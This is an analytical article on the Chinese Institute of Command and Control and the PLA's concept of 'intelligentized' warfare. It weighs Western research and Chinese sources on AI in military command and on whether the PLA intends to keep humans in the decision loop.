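# Western analysis of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control and the PLA's "intelligentized" warfare

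## The Chinese Institute of Command and Control and the idea of intelligentized warfare

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC, 中国指挥与控制学会) is a learned society for officers, engineers and academics who work on command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation, decide what to do and direct their forces. It holds conferences, publishes papers and has run war-gaming contests. People outside the field follow it largely because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects artificial intelligence to change the way it fights. The PLA makes public only part of its thinking on the subject, so outsiders also read the papers of a society in which Chinese officers discuss AI with defence engineers.

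In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania used the institute's activities, including a war-gaming contest that year, as evidence of how the PLA thinks about AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence policy think tank in Washington, published it. Three other American organizations have produced much of the later research: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University; CNA, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for the US Navy; and RAND, a nonprofit that does a large share of its work for the US government and military.

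### A learned society with officers in it

The institute was founded on 16 September 2012. It claims to be the only national-level academic society in its field, in a self-description included in an AbeBooks listing for a volume of conference papers. It is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees social organizations in China, and works under the direct leadership of the China Association for Science and Technology, the party-led federation of the country's scientific societies. It can nominate candidates for membership of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. As of September 2025, it had 14,000 individual members, 229 institutional members, 146 council members and 57 branches, most of them technical committees on particular subjects.

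That arrangement does not put the institute in the PLA's chain of command. It directs no units, and its conference papers are not binding, but officers have run it. Dai Hao, its chairman in 2016, was also a researcher at the PLA's 61st Research Institute. A profile titled *费爱国* names Fei Aiguo as chairman. Fei, an air force engineer born in 1955, is a technical major general, a rank for specialists rather than commanders. He led the development of the PLA's first airborne data link, a radio network that aircraft and ground stations use to share what they detect. He presumably followed Dai, but the profile is undated, so it is unclear who holds the post today.

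The institute defines its field broadly. In July 2016 it launched China's first report on command and control as an academic discipline, and Zhang Su (2016) covered the launch for the China News Service in *中国首部《指挥与控制学科发展报告》发布 周献中教授介绍报告内容*. The report described the discipline as the use of automation, information technology and AI to coordinate groups of people as they gather and analyze intelligence, make decisions, issue orders and check that the orders are carried out. It called the field common to military and civilian use (军民共用) and gave flood relief, firefighting, air traffic control and factory scheduling as civilian examples. The 2025 conference also covered both military and civilian topics, including special operations, data links, smart cities and supply chains.

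The military plays a larger part in the field than the list of topics suggests. Zhou Xianzhong, a Nanjing University professor who was deputy head of the drafting panel, told reporters at the launch that many of the field's cutting-edge technologies came from the military and were therefore secret. Jiang Jie of People's Daily Online reported his remarks in an English article, which Nanjing University reprinted beneath Zhang Su's. Zhou said that many of the researchers also came from military academies and from institutes with military backgrounds. He was rather critical of their work, saying that the theory lacked innovation and that much of it had never been used in an actual programme. According to the panel's report, simulation and modelling were the most common subjects of Chinese papers in the field between 2010 and 2015, while cyberspace did not make the top ten. That could mean that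 few people worked on cyberspace, or that those who did could not publish.

The institute's best-known activity is the annual China Conference on Command and Control, which met for the thirteenth time in Beijing in May 2025. Springer publishes proceedings in English with the institute as editor, and the *Proceedings of 2023 11th China Conference on Command and Control* (2024) run to 740 pages. One paper in that volume describes building an air-combat agent, a program that learns to fight by playing against itself. Another, *Intelligent Command and Control and Its Envisioned Future Typical Modes* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), discusses the forms that command with AI may take. The institute also publishes the *Journal of Command and Control* and a newsletter, and gives science and technology awards.

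The institute's smaller events show more plainly who meets whom. Li and Zhang's *全国电磁环境预测与控制学术会议成功举行* describes a conference in Harbin that the institute's electromagnetic spectrum committee co-hosted in August 2017. About 180 people attended from more than 30 institutions, including a naval aviation university, civilian universities in Xi'an and Nanjing, and the state groups that build China's missiles, warships and military electronics. An engineer from the naval university gave the opening talk, about sensing and combining information on the maritime battlefield. A March 2023 youth forum on swarm intelligence, in which many machines coordinate without each being centrally directed, had a similar mix of hosts. Zhang Anqi's *7th Youth Forum on Swarm Intelligence and Cooperative Control Held* (2023) lists Beihang University and a Shenyang aircraft design institute among them.

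The institute has also held a trade fair, the China Military and Civilian Integration Expo. At a seminar there in July 2017, Yang Wei, a senior figure at the state aircraft maker AVIC, predicted that big data and AI would make agility with information more important to air superiority than fighter jets and pilots. People's Daily Online's *China expected to overtake West in future air operations with big data* (2017) presented this as an opening for China to overtake the West. Yang was speaking for himself, or at most for his company, but his argument is in line with a theory of war that PLA writers had been developing for some time.

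### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists classify wars by what decides them. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, published by the PLA's own think tank, the Academy of Military Science, names materials, energy and information as the three elements of warfare. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, by Iida, explains that the book uses these elements to distinguish two eras. In mechanized warfare (机械化战争), an army wins by applying materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized warfare (信息化战争), information technology and networks become decisive. Forces that share information fight jointly and efficiently, and they can paralyse an enemy's command system, for example by cyberattack, without having to destroy its troops.

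China's 2015 defence white paper based its military strategy on preparing for "informatized local wars". The next white paper, in 2019, repeated that war was becoming informatized and added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for the form of war it expects next, in which AI is as important as information technology was before.

The Chinese government has never published an official definition of intelligentized warfare. Much of the argument over its meaning has appeared in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, and many contributors teach at the National Defense University, the PLA's school for senior officers. Li Shijiang and two co-authors at that university offer the shortest definition, which Iida translates as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, also of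 the National Defense University, defines it more specifically as integrated warfare that relies on an internet of things (a network of connected sensors and machines) and uses intelligentized weapons and matching methods in seven domains: land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and human cognition.

Chinese writers disagree about how new intelligentized warfare is. Li Minghai argues that the way a society fights follows from the way it produces. Farming societies fought with spears and swords, industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, and an age in which AI takes over calculation from the human brain will have its own kind of war. Wang Li, of the state electronics group CETC, thinks intelligentized warfare builds on informatization and will change it gradually. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college go further and call it the highest form of informatized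 warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position in between. He argues that the new warfare must also be informatized, because AI is a kind of information technology, but that AI could still bring a change as large as mechanization or nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. Iida thinks most participants in the PLA debate could agree on something like this, which seems right, though it leaves open how much warfare will change.

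Chinese writers also use "intelligentization" in different senses. Major General Wang Kebin, who directed the PLA's informatization department, divided China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networking and intelligentization. He treated intelligentization as the last stage of the information era, whereas Li Minghai sees it as the start of the next era. The word alone therefore doesn't show whether a Chinese author expects a new era or a further stage of the current one.

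Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are only one part of intelligentized warfare, though Western discussion often treats the two as the same. Kania lists intelligent unmanned systems alongside several uses in which AI fires no weapons: combining and analysing intelligence, simulation and training, attack and defence in information warfare, and support for commanders' decisions. Chinese writers give a great deal of attention to decision support, which does not require autonomous weapons. Xu Chunlei and colleagues, writing in *PLA Daily* in 2020, expect AI to play a part in every step of command and decision-making. They argue that today's command systems are external tools that collect and pass on information for a commander, while future ones will extend the commander's brain, and human and machine will decide jointly.

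In *New Tech, New Concepts*, a commentary carried by the Hudson Institute in Washington, Takagi argues that the core idea of intelligentized warfare is to control the enemy's will directly, by using AI to influence presidents, legislators, commanders and ordinary citizens. In Takagi's view, this appeals to Beijing because it might allow China to take Taiwan without a conventional war. Takagi's main example comes from the strategist Pang Hongliang, who proposed intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. Pang imagines a tiny unmanned device, perhaps shaped like a small animal, that slips into a leader's room and threatens the leader or the leader's family, while disinformation prepares the public to accept the surrender that follows. Takagi complains that American accounts miss this cognitive side of the concept. The US Defense Department's 2021 report on the Chinese military defined intelligentized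 warfare as "expanded use of AI and other advanced technologies at every level of warfare" and did not mention cognition in the definition.

Takagi is right to include cognition, since Li Minghai's definition does too, but only as one of seven domains. The definition by Li Shijiang and colleagues doesn't mention it. Takagi also warns that foreigners often mistake the personal writings of Chinese officers for policy. The standard case is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two air force colonels that China never adopted as strategy and that appeared in English with a subtitle about a master plan to destroy America. He exempts Pang from the warning because, he says, Xi Jinping has officially adopted Pang's theory. This overstates what the government did in 2019, which was to adopt a term, in half a sentence and without a definition. Pang is only one of the people who use that term. Takagi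 doubts that the method would work. He compares it with the Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet's prediction in the 1920s that citizens under bombardment would force their governments to make peace, which did not happen in the Second World War.

### AlphaGo and the machine commander

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game about capturing territory. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players had long attributed their skill partly to intuition. In *数字化* ("digitalization"), an essay published in The Strategy Bridge in June 2017, Kania argues that the match shaped PLA thinking about AI the way other countries' wars had shaped its thinking before.

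Her explanation starts with how the PLA studies war. The PLA has little recent combat experience, and it treats war as the subject of a "military science", using simulation and war-gaming to find out which concepts suit current technology. To officers trained this way, AlphaGo's ability to out-plan a master seemed to show that a machine could handle the kind of analysis and strategy that command in war requires, and might find moves that no human would. The inference is loose, because commanders, unlike Go players, cannot see the whole field and do not fight under fixed rules.

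Senior bodies took it up all the same. The journal *China Military Science* held a workshop on what the match implied for command decisions and published a summary that April. In August the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi Jinping that commands the PLA, called for using AI in the joint operations command system. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the commission's Science and Technology Commission, said in March 2017 that AI would lead to a profound military revolution, changing equipment, styles of operation and how units are organized. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. Some PLA writers went on to anticipate the battlefield "singularity" of Kania's title, the point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making.

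Chinese interest in using AI for military command predated AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, though the match provided a widely watched demonstration of the technology. Chinese researchers had already studied Deep Green, a project from the 2000s by the US defence research agency DARPA, meant to predict how a battle would develop and compare a commander's options. In December 2015, *People's Daily* profiled Liu Zhong, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, for building an "external brain" for command and control. Pang Hongliang announced the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution in *PLA Daily* in late January 2016, about six weeks before the match.

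In July 2016 the institute launched its report on the discipline and, on the same day, held its second forum on intelligent command and control, chaired by Dai Hao. Liu Zhong was among the speakers. According to Zhang Su, the talk that caught the audience's interest was "From AlphaGo to AlphaEagle", by Huang Changqiang of the Air Force Engineering University, on autonomous combat by unmanned aircraft.

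## What the institute's conferences and papers can show about the Chinese military

The July 2016 forum was part of a series. The institute had held its first forum on intelligent command and control in Beijing in April 2015, and by June 2017 its annual conference was drawing headlines about command systems for intelligent unmanned operations. Kania cites the series in one sentence of *Battlefield Singularity* as a sign that the institute had been focusing on AI in command for several years.

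In January 2016 the institute signed a cooperation agreement with Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Dai Hao, then the institute's chairman, said the partnership would help bring cloud computing and AI to the PLA's command information systems. In September 2017 the institute sponsored a national final in AI and war-gaming at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defense University. A program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat the human teams 7 to 1.

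Fewer than ten of the more than 300 endnotes in Kania's report cover these events. She relies far more on *PLA Daily*, military journals, patents, official plans and press reports, and she also spoke to academics at the National Defense University. She does not name the documents behind some of her claims about what research the PLA funds but offers them on request, so a reader cannot check those claims from the report alone.

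She cautions that her references to "the PLA" do not imply that its leaders share one view. She also acknowledges that she cannot judge from open sources how sophisticated a reported advance is, and calls her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative".

### From a conference speech to a weapon

Treating the institute's events as a guide to future Chinese forces assumes that the speakers have ties to the PLA, that their words reflect what the PLA thinks, and that the PLA will build what it thinks about. Kania never sets out these assumptions, and she hedges the last one with "may" and "could", but her use of the institute depends on each of them to some degree.

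The institute's ties to the military are the easiest part to establish. Dai Hao also worked for the 61st Research Institute, which took a leading role in developing the PLA's integrated command platform. Li Deyi, a major general and specialist in command automation, was involved with the institute and also worked at the 61st. But Li also chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, had an affiliation with Tsinghua University and worked on self-driving cars. When he gave a talk on AI, he could have been speaking as a general, an academic or the head of a scientific society.

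Shi Haiming, who held posts at both the institute and a PLA university, presents the same difficulty. A foreign reader will probably take the same paper as a military view if it lists his university affiliation and as a civilian scholar's work if it lists the institute. Neither affiliation shows whether a superior requested, approved or even read the paper. Dual posts like these are good evidence of contact between the institute and the PLA, but poor evidence of whose view a particular statement represents.

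Inferring the PLA's views from those of the speakers is much harder. Kania expects technical officers and operational commanders to differ in how well they understand AI and how much they want it. The officers who have led the institute come from the technical side, so its events probably overrepresent that side's opinions. Secrecy also makes the events less representative. Kania finds the 61st Research Institute's activities hard to follow and suggests that limits on publication may be the reason. If so, an open conference would leave out some of the most important work.

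Even if the whole PLA shared a view, someone would still have to pay for a weapons system based on it, find data to train the system, test it and teach units to use it. The PLA's earlier push for information technology had strong support from top leaders, but Kania notes that it brought inefficiency and corruption along with real advances.

Her best example of an idea that reached the troops is Liu Zhong's "external brain", which is unconnected to the institute's conferences. His team had reportedly supplied it to some units by December 2015, at least as an experiment. This is better evidence than any speech, but it comes from press profiles that were written to celebrate Liu and give little detail about what the system did. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders still cannot accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI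 into its forces.

### What a score of 7 to 1 means

The war-gaming final is the most striking of the three events, but it is easy to overinterpret. If the score stands for eight separate games, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a program evenly matched with its opponents would win seven or more of the eight only about 3.5 per cent of the time (9 chances in 256). CASIA-Prophet was probably better than those teams at that game.

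How much that matters depends on the game and the teams, but Kania does not report the rules, how much of the map each side could see, or whether the human players were experienced officers. A developer can also run a war game repeatedly to produce training data, but cannot do the same with a real war. Three months before the final, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao had warned in *PLA Daily* that an army struggles to collect complete data even about itself, and that data about an expected enemy is harder to get. They also thought that the creative side of command was beyond machines for now.

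CASIA stands for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a civilian research body. Its program competed on the premises of a PLA college, in a contest run by a learned society, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control. China's policy of military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian and military organizations, is meant to produce this kind of cooperation. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control had been preparing the contest since at least March 2017, which suggests more than a passing interest.

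None of it shows that a PLA unit received the program, or that the PLA changed its doctrine because of the result. Kania discusses the contest under simulation and training, which seems the right place for it. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who led computerized war-gaming at the National Defense University, was interested in an AI "Blue Force", the PLA's name for the side that plays the enemy in an exercise. A program that plays war games well could serve as an opponent for officers in training long before anyone trusted it to advise a commander in battle.

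### Which Chinese sources carry authority

Chinese texts about AI and war vary widely in how far they commit anyone to what they say. The table ranks them roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Type of source | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission decisions, national plans, defence white papers | Official policy, usually in general terms | The 2017 national AI plan, which lists support for command decisions among its uses |
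| Articles in the name of a commission department | That department's priorities | The Joint Staff Department's August 2016 call for AI in joint command |
| Academy of Military Science texts | How the PLA's strategists describe war | *The Science of Military Strategy* |
| Statements by senior officers | The view of someone with influence over money or forces | Liu Guozhi's prediction of a military revolution |
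| Commentary in *PLA Daily* | Ideas that the PLA allows its members to debate in public | Chen and Zhou on machine commanders |
| Journal articles | Expert opinion and technical problems | Studies of Deep Green |
| Conference papers and society events | The participants' interests and contacts | The Sugon agreement and the 2017 contest |

The order of the rows is a matter of judgement, and neighbouring rows could sometimes be swapped. A general's article in *PLA Daily* may carry more weight than the same general's remarks at a ceremony. The most authoritative texts also tend to be the vaguest, as the 2019 white paper was, while a conference paper may describe an algorithm in full. An analyst who read only the sources at the top of the table would learn what China has decided to pursue but almost nothing about how it is going about it.

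Patents and procurement notices don't fit well in the ranking by authority, because their value has little to do with it. A procurement notice shows that someone with a budget wanted something built, but it isn't evidence of doctrine. A patent shows that someone worked on a problem. Kania cites one for a system that would let a single operator control several drones.

How far a statement can be trusted also depends on its intended audience. In 2016 the state newspaper *China Daily* quoted the missile designer Wang Changqing as saying that future Chinese cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI. Kania points out that the article was in English and therefore meant for Western readers. The claim may still have been true, but the article was partly meant to impress foreigners.

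### Self-promotion and borrowed ideas

Specialists tend to think their own field is important, and they gain funding and standing if others agree. A society for command and control will naturally hold conferences where people say the future of war depends on command and control. Dai Hao made his remarks about Sugon to mark a new partnership, an occasion on which he was unlikely to express doubts. Kania sees the same motive inside the PLA, where she expects the services might use intelligentization to compete for resources. She also describes some Chinese enthusiasm for AI as "perhaps irrational".

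This affects one of her main conclusions, that the PLA gives unusual weight to AI in command and simulation while the US military has concentrated on more immediate, tactical uses. Some of her evidence comes from people who work on command and simulation and may be promoting their own field. That can't explain all of it, because the Joint Staff Department, which has many other things to spend money on, also asked for AI in joint command.

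Chinese authors also take many of their ideas from the United States. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s for keeping America's military lead through AI, robotics and related technologies. Hu Xiaofeng and his colleagues, among others, studied Deep Green. Kania finds that PLA writers seem to have adapted their terms for human-machine cooperation mainly from American texts, often without defining them clearly.

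A Chinese article that describes an American project shows that its author reads American sources. It may also show what the author fears or would like China to have, but it gives little evidence of a distinctly Chinese plan. Analysis of such articles risks becoming circular, because an American analyst can find a familiar idea in a Chinese journal, take it as a Chinese intention and use it to argue for more American spending, which Chinese authors then study.

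Later research has the same problem. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) cites an article by Zeng Zilin for several Chinese worries about AI, including that its decisions are hard to explain and that false inputs can fool it. But Zeng was writing about how the US Army was adopting AI. Bresnick also cites Chinese authors who warn that cyberattacks could set off a war. In an endnote, he includes a reviewer's objection that Chinese analysts rarely discuss this danger and that one of these authors might be relaying an American view.

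### Later studies with defined samples

Later researchers mostly study a set of documents chosen by a stated rule, rather than relying on a single revealing event. This makes their work easier to check, although the choice of documents still affects what they find.

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) collected 52 articles published in six Chinese newspapers between 18 October 2017, the day Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at a Party congress, and 1 December 2020. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 per cent of the articles, and writers from the Academy of Military Science wrote over a quarter. Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted the articles by theme and found broad agreement that data, algorithms and computing power would be the foundations of the new warfare, but no agreed definition of it. They concluded that the PLA had no official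 understanding of the concept yet and would probably need one before it could write doctrine. They also warned that newspaper commentators may be out of touch with the technology.

Bresnick, at CSET, used journals instead. He searched China's main academic database for articles published from 2020 to 2022, read 130 that concerned military AI, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of those, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics outside the PLA 12. The remaining 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

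Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the Chinese military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others noted that China had not fought a war in over four decades and so lacked combat data, and that exercises were a poor substitute. Researchers also criticized Chinese sensors, military standards and methods of testing AI, and most thought the United States was ahead. These criticisms are a useful corrective to conference speeches and press profiles, since an author has little to gain by inventing weaknesses in front of colleagues.

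Bresnick picked 59 of the 130 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can harm a career. If an article urges China to develop better sensors, he infers that the present ones are not good enough. That is reasonable in a country with censorship, but some authors may only have been seeking funding.

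RAND's review covers a later period. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with officers' statements and news reports. They found a strong emphasis on using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and frequent discussion of logistics. Writers in the journals also worried about scarce data and about commanders who do not understand AI, much like the writers Bresnick studied. The evidence of a data shortage is stronger because it comes from two samples from different years. Wang and colleagues caution that journals may not reflect what the PLA does in practice, so they also examined publicly reported cases of the PLA using AI.

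Procurement notices are closer to practice than conferences and papers. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted, among other things, software to predict the course of international events, tools for finding American ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once from over 200 miles away. Many requests concerned decision-support systems, which process information or propose courses of action while a human formally decides.

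These notices are much better evidence of intention than a conference talk because they invite companies to bid for work, but they are still only requests. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The notices don't cover classified purchases. Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual notices, which have disappeared from the internet and which they consider sensitive, so outsiders have to trust their reading, as they did with Kania's unpublished documents.

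The institute barely appears in the CNA and CSET studies. Pollpeter and Kerrigan drew their sample only from newspapers, and the procurement notices came from the PLA itself. Bresnick cites one article from the *Journal of Command and Control*, the title of the institute's journal. He uses the article, a 2020 paper on data links by Chen Chi-Lian and colleagues, mainly for its ideas about sturdier communications networks. His search terms paired AI or machine learning with weapons, deterrence, nuclear arms and strategic stability. They could easily have missed a paper purely about command, the subject of most of the institute's publications.

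The choice of sources can change the answer to a basic question, such as whether the PLA wants AI to make up for weak officers. Kania thought in 2017 that it might. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for the argument in their 52 newspaper articles and did not find it. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, and Wang and colleagues list the idea among the uses to watch for. An officer would find it awkward to argue in *PLA Daily* that his superiors need AI to make up for their weaknesses, so the argument's absence from the newspapers is weak evidence that nobody in the PLA holds the view.

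## Whether the PLA intends to keep humans in control

Military writers usually describe how much of a decision officers leave to AI in terms of a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop (人在回路中), a person approves each action. For example, if radar detects a missile and software recommends firing, the system doesn't fire until an operator agrees. With a human on the loop (人在回路上), the system fires by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the decision, though people still designed the weapon and chose where to switch it on.

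Chinese engineers were distinguishing humans "in the loop" from humans "on the loop" years before AlphaGo. Kania cites a 2010 article on drone control in the journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology as an example. It is harder to tell whether the PLA would give up human approval to fight faster.

### The battlefield singularity

Kania attributes the idea of a battlefield singularity (奇点), the point at which combat outpaces human decisions, to "certain PLA thinkers", but all four endnotes supporting her account cite the same article. Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, published it on China Military Online on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. The idea did not come from the institute, and one article can't establish how many officers share it.

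In Kania's summary, Chen expected intelligent machines to do most of the fighting while humans remained planners, administrators and commanders. Humans would no longer be able to stay in the loop, but they would remain on the loop with ultimate authority. Kania goes further, writing that some in the PLA recognize that future warfare could require taking humans out of the loop. She cites no source for this, and she adds in a footnote that the PLA probably had no consensus on the matter.

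The argument that many readers have taken from her report runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will make combat faster than human thought.
2. A force that waits for a person to approve each action will then lose to one that doesn't.
3. The PLA values speed and has said little about legal or ethical limits on military AI.
4. So the PLA may accept taking humans out of the loop.

Kania's own view was milder. She thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop, but expected it to worry about losing control of its machines. She thought an early move to full autonomy was unlikely, partly because the PLA likes to centralize control and partly because its leaders see advantages in combining human and machine intelligence. Liu Guozhi, the general who predicted a military revolution, called that combination the highest form of future intelligence.

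### Which decisions need machine speed

The premises about speed are true of some decisions and false of others. Suppose a ship has two minutes to stop 60 approaching drones. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve only 24. Requiring approval for each shot would mean losing the ship, which is why navies have automated much of their missile defence. A government deciding whether to start a war is not under the same time pressure.

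Some PLA writers draw this distinction. Iida describes an April 2019 article in *PLA Daily* by Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, who divide command into three levels. At the tactical level, they want AI to have command authority in air, missile and network defence, because human reactions are too slow. They make exceptions for politically sensitive operations, special objectives and complex environments, where humans should command directly. At the campaign level, commanders could hand AI part of the work of planning operations, choosing targets and allocating resources. Strategic decisions, such as when to start or stop fighting and whether to use weapons that cause mass casualties, should stay with humans however good the technology becomes.

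Other Chinese writers take positions on either side of Yuan and colleagues. Li Minghai thinks that advances in neural networks could eventually let AI make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's armoured forces academy, argues that humans will remain the decisive factor in intelligentized warfare. Yuan and colleagues are the most useful of the three sources because they specify which decisions they would give to machines. They would let machines fire in some battles, which would be a real loss of human control, but their proposals fall far short of automating a war.

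Speed is also of little use if the faster side makes worse decisions. Kania found it unclear when, or whether, greater autonomy would bring a clear advantage. If it did, every army would face pressure to adopt it, including the American one. Ashton Carter, then US defence secretary, had said that the US military would "never" pursue true autonomy, but Kania doubted that the commitment to keep humans in charge would be easy to sustain. This pressure alone is therefore no reason to expect China to give up human control first. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Kania quotes, offered a reason when he predicted that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they regard people as the weak part of the machine.

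The third premise, about legal and ethical limits, was reasonable in 2017. Kania found only limited discussion of such problems in PLA writing. She also doubted that law would restrain the PLA much, since the PLA has little experience applying the law of armed conflict and tends to treat international law as something to exploit, an approach it calls "legal warfare" (法律战).

The discussion has since grown. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the Japanese officer Takagi reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles. According to the US National Defense University's summary, he found that the PLA acknowledges ethical dilemmas as well as malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng describe one such dilemma, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning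 AI on a par with human intelligence. They argue that AGI weapons will deter an enemy much less if humans keep the authority to fire, but that handing it over puts life and death in the hands of machines that have no relation to humans. They conclude that AI must remain subject to human control, though they don't say whether that means humans in the loop or on it. Hu's caution doesn't come from a lack of interest in the technology, since he is the general who led the PLA's computerized war-gaming.

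More discussion of human control doesn't necessarily mean more restraint. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) still finds the PLA "relatively pragmatic" about keeping humans in the loop compared with Western militaries. She writes that it looks for whatever works in battle and has not treated traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement, although its leaders value the human element. Her account is a better guide than the 2017 premise. It suggests that the PLA would automate a decision where it saw a military advantage, and would otherwise keep a person involved.

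### Whom the Party would rather trust

The PLA's habits of command could lead it either to keep humans in control or to hand decisions to machines. Senior officers are reluctant to delegate, and better communications have made this worse by helping them bypass intermediate commanders and direct small units themselves, a practice the PLA calls skip-echelon command (越级指挥). Officers who won't delegate to their subordinates may also refuse to delegate to an algorithm. The Party also has political reasons to be wary of software. Kania discusses whether AI could seem a threat to the Party's authority and mentions, among other incidents, that the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots in 2017 after they criticized the Party.

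But leaders who distrust their officers may find a machine attractive. Since 2015 Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, have complained that some commanders suffer from the "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Nouwens, writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute, also raises the problem of disloyalty. If corruption persists in the senior ranks, she argues, the leadership could use AI-enabled command to bypass officers it doesn't trust. Chinese researchers hope eventually to build a "command brain", but she describes this as a distant goal, held back by political risk, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people.

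RAND has studied the same problem of delegation, but to people rather than machines. Under mission command, a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a longer study of Chinese military writings. Some PLA researchers favour mission command because they expect new technology and large volumes of data to overwhelm commanders at the top. Military Times covered the full study when it came out in October 2025, in *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*, and described reformers as beginning to push for the change.

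Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the Party's preference for central control to make the PLA's adoption of mission command uneven and incomplete. They describe three possible outcomes. If the PLA fully embraced mission command, it would decide faster and keep fighting when an enemy cut its communications. If it stayed centralized, it would decide more slowly and less well. In the intermediate case, senior leaders might support mission command while mid-level commanders still distrusted their subordinates. Some units would then perform well, others would exceed their authority, and senior commanders would bypass the chain of command more often.

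Their study doesn't address whether the PLA will delegate to AI, but it helps show the choices. An army whose headquarters is too slow can trust junior officers to act, let machines at the front act, or give headquarters software that helps it keep up. The last option probably suits the Party best, because a few senior people could direct more of the battle without trusting anyone new. Centralization is therefore a reason to expect heavy use of AI at headquarters and to doubt that the PLA will rush to give weapons full autonomy.

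This may overstate how rigid the PLA is. Kania finds that its regional theatre commands try to combine central direction with initiative by front-line commanders, and she warns against dismissing a decade of better training. In her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, she disputes the common view that the PLA is uniformly centralized, arguing that Chinese leaders loosen or tighten control in different kinds and levels of warfare according to the risks and benefits. If they treat machines the same way, they might let software act autonomously against incoming missiles but give it no autonomy over nuclear weapons, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues proposed.

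*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) makes the strongest claim that distrust is driving the PLA towards AI. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Their removal left the seven-seat commission with only Xi and a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi may be betting that technology can make up for the damage. The essay builds on *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), in which Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that Chinese leaders may use decision-support systems to compensate for weak officers.

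Lim shows that such a bet would be plausible but not that Xi has made it. The Joint Staff Department was already asking for AI in joint command in August 2016, so these purges cannot explain where the interest came from. Lim is more convincing on why the bet might fail. Software that advises on readiness or logistics depends on reports from units, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to send false ones. At the end of 2025 the commission warned against "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary rules. A leader who turns to AI because he distrusts his officers would still depend on the information they provide. Systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines, are less exposed to this problem.

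### Counting the promise in *PLA Daily*

*PLA Daily* does not publicly support replacing commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and drew the counts from about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times as many |
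| Assert the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times as many |
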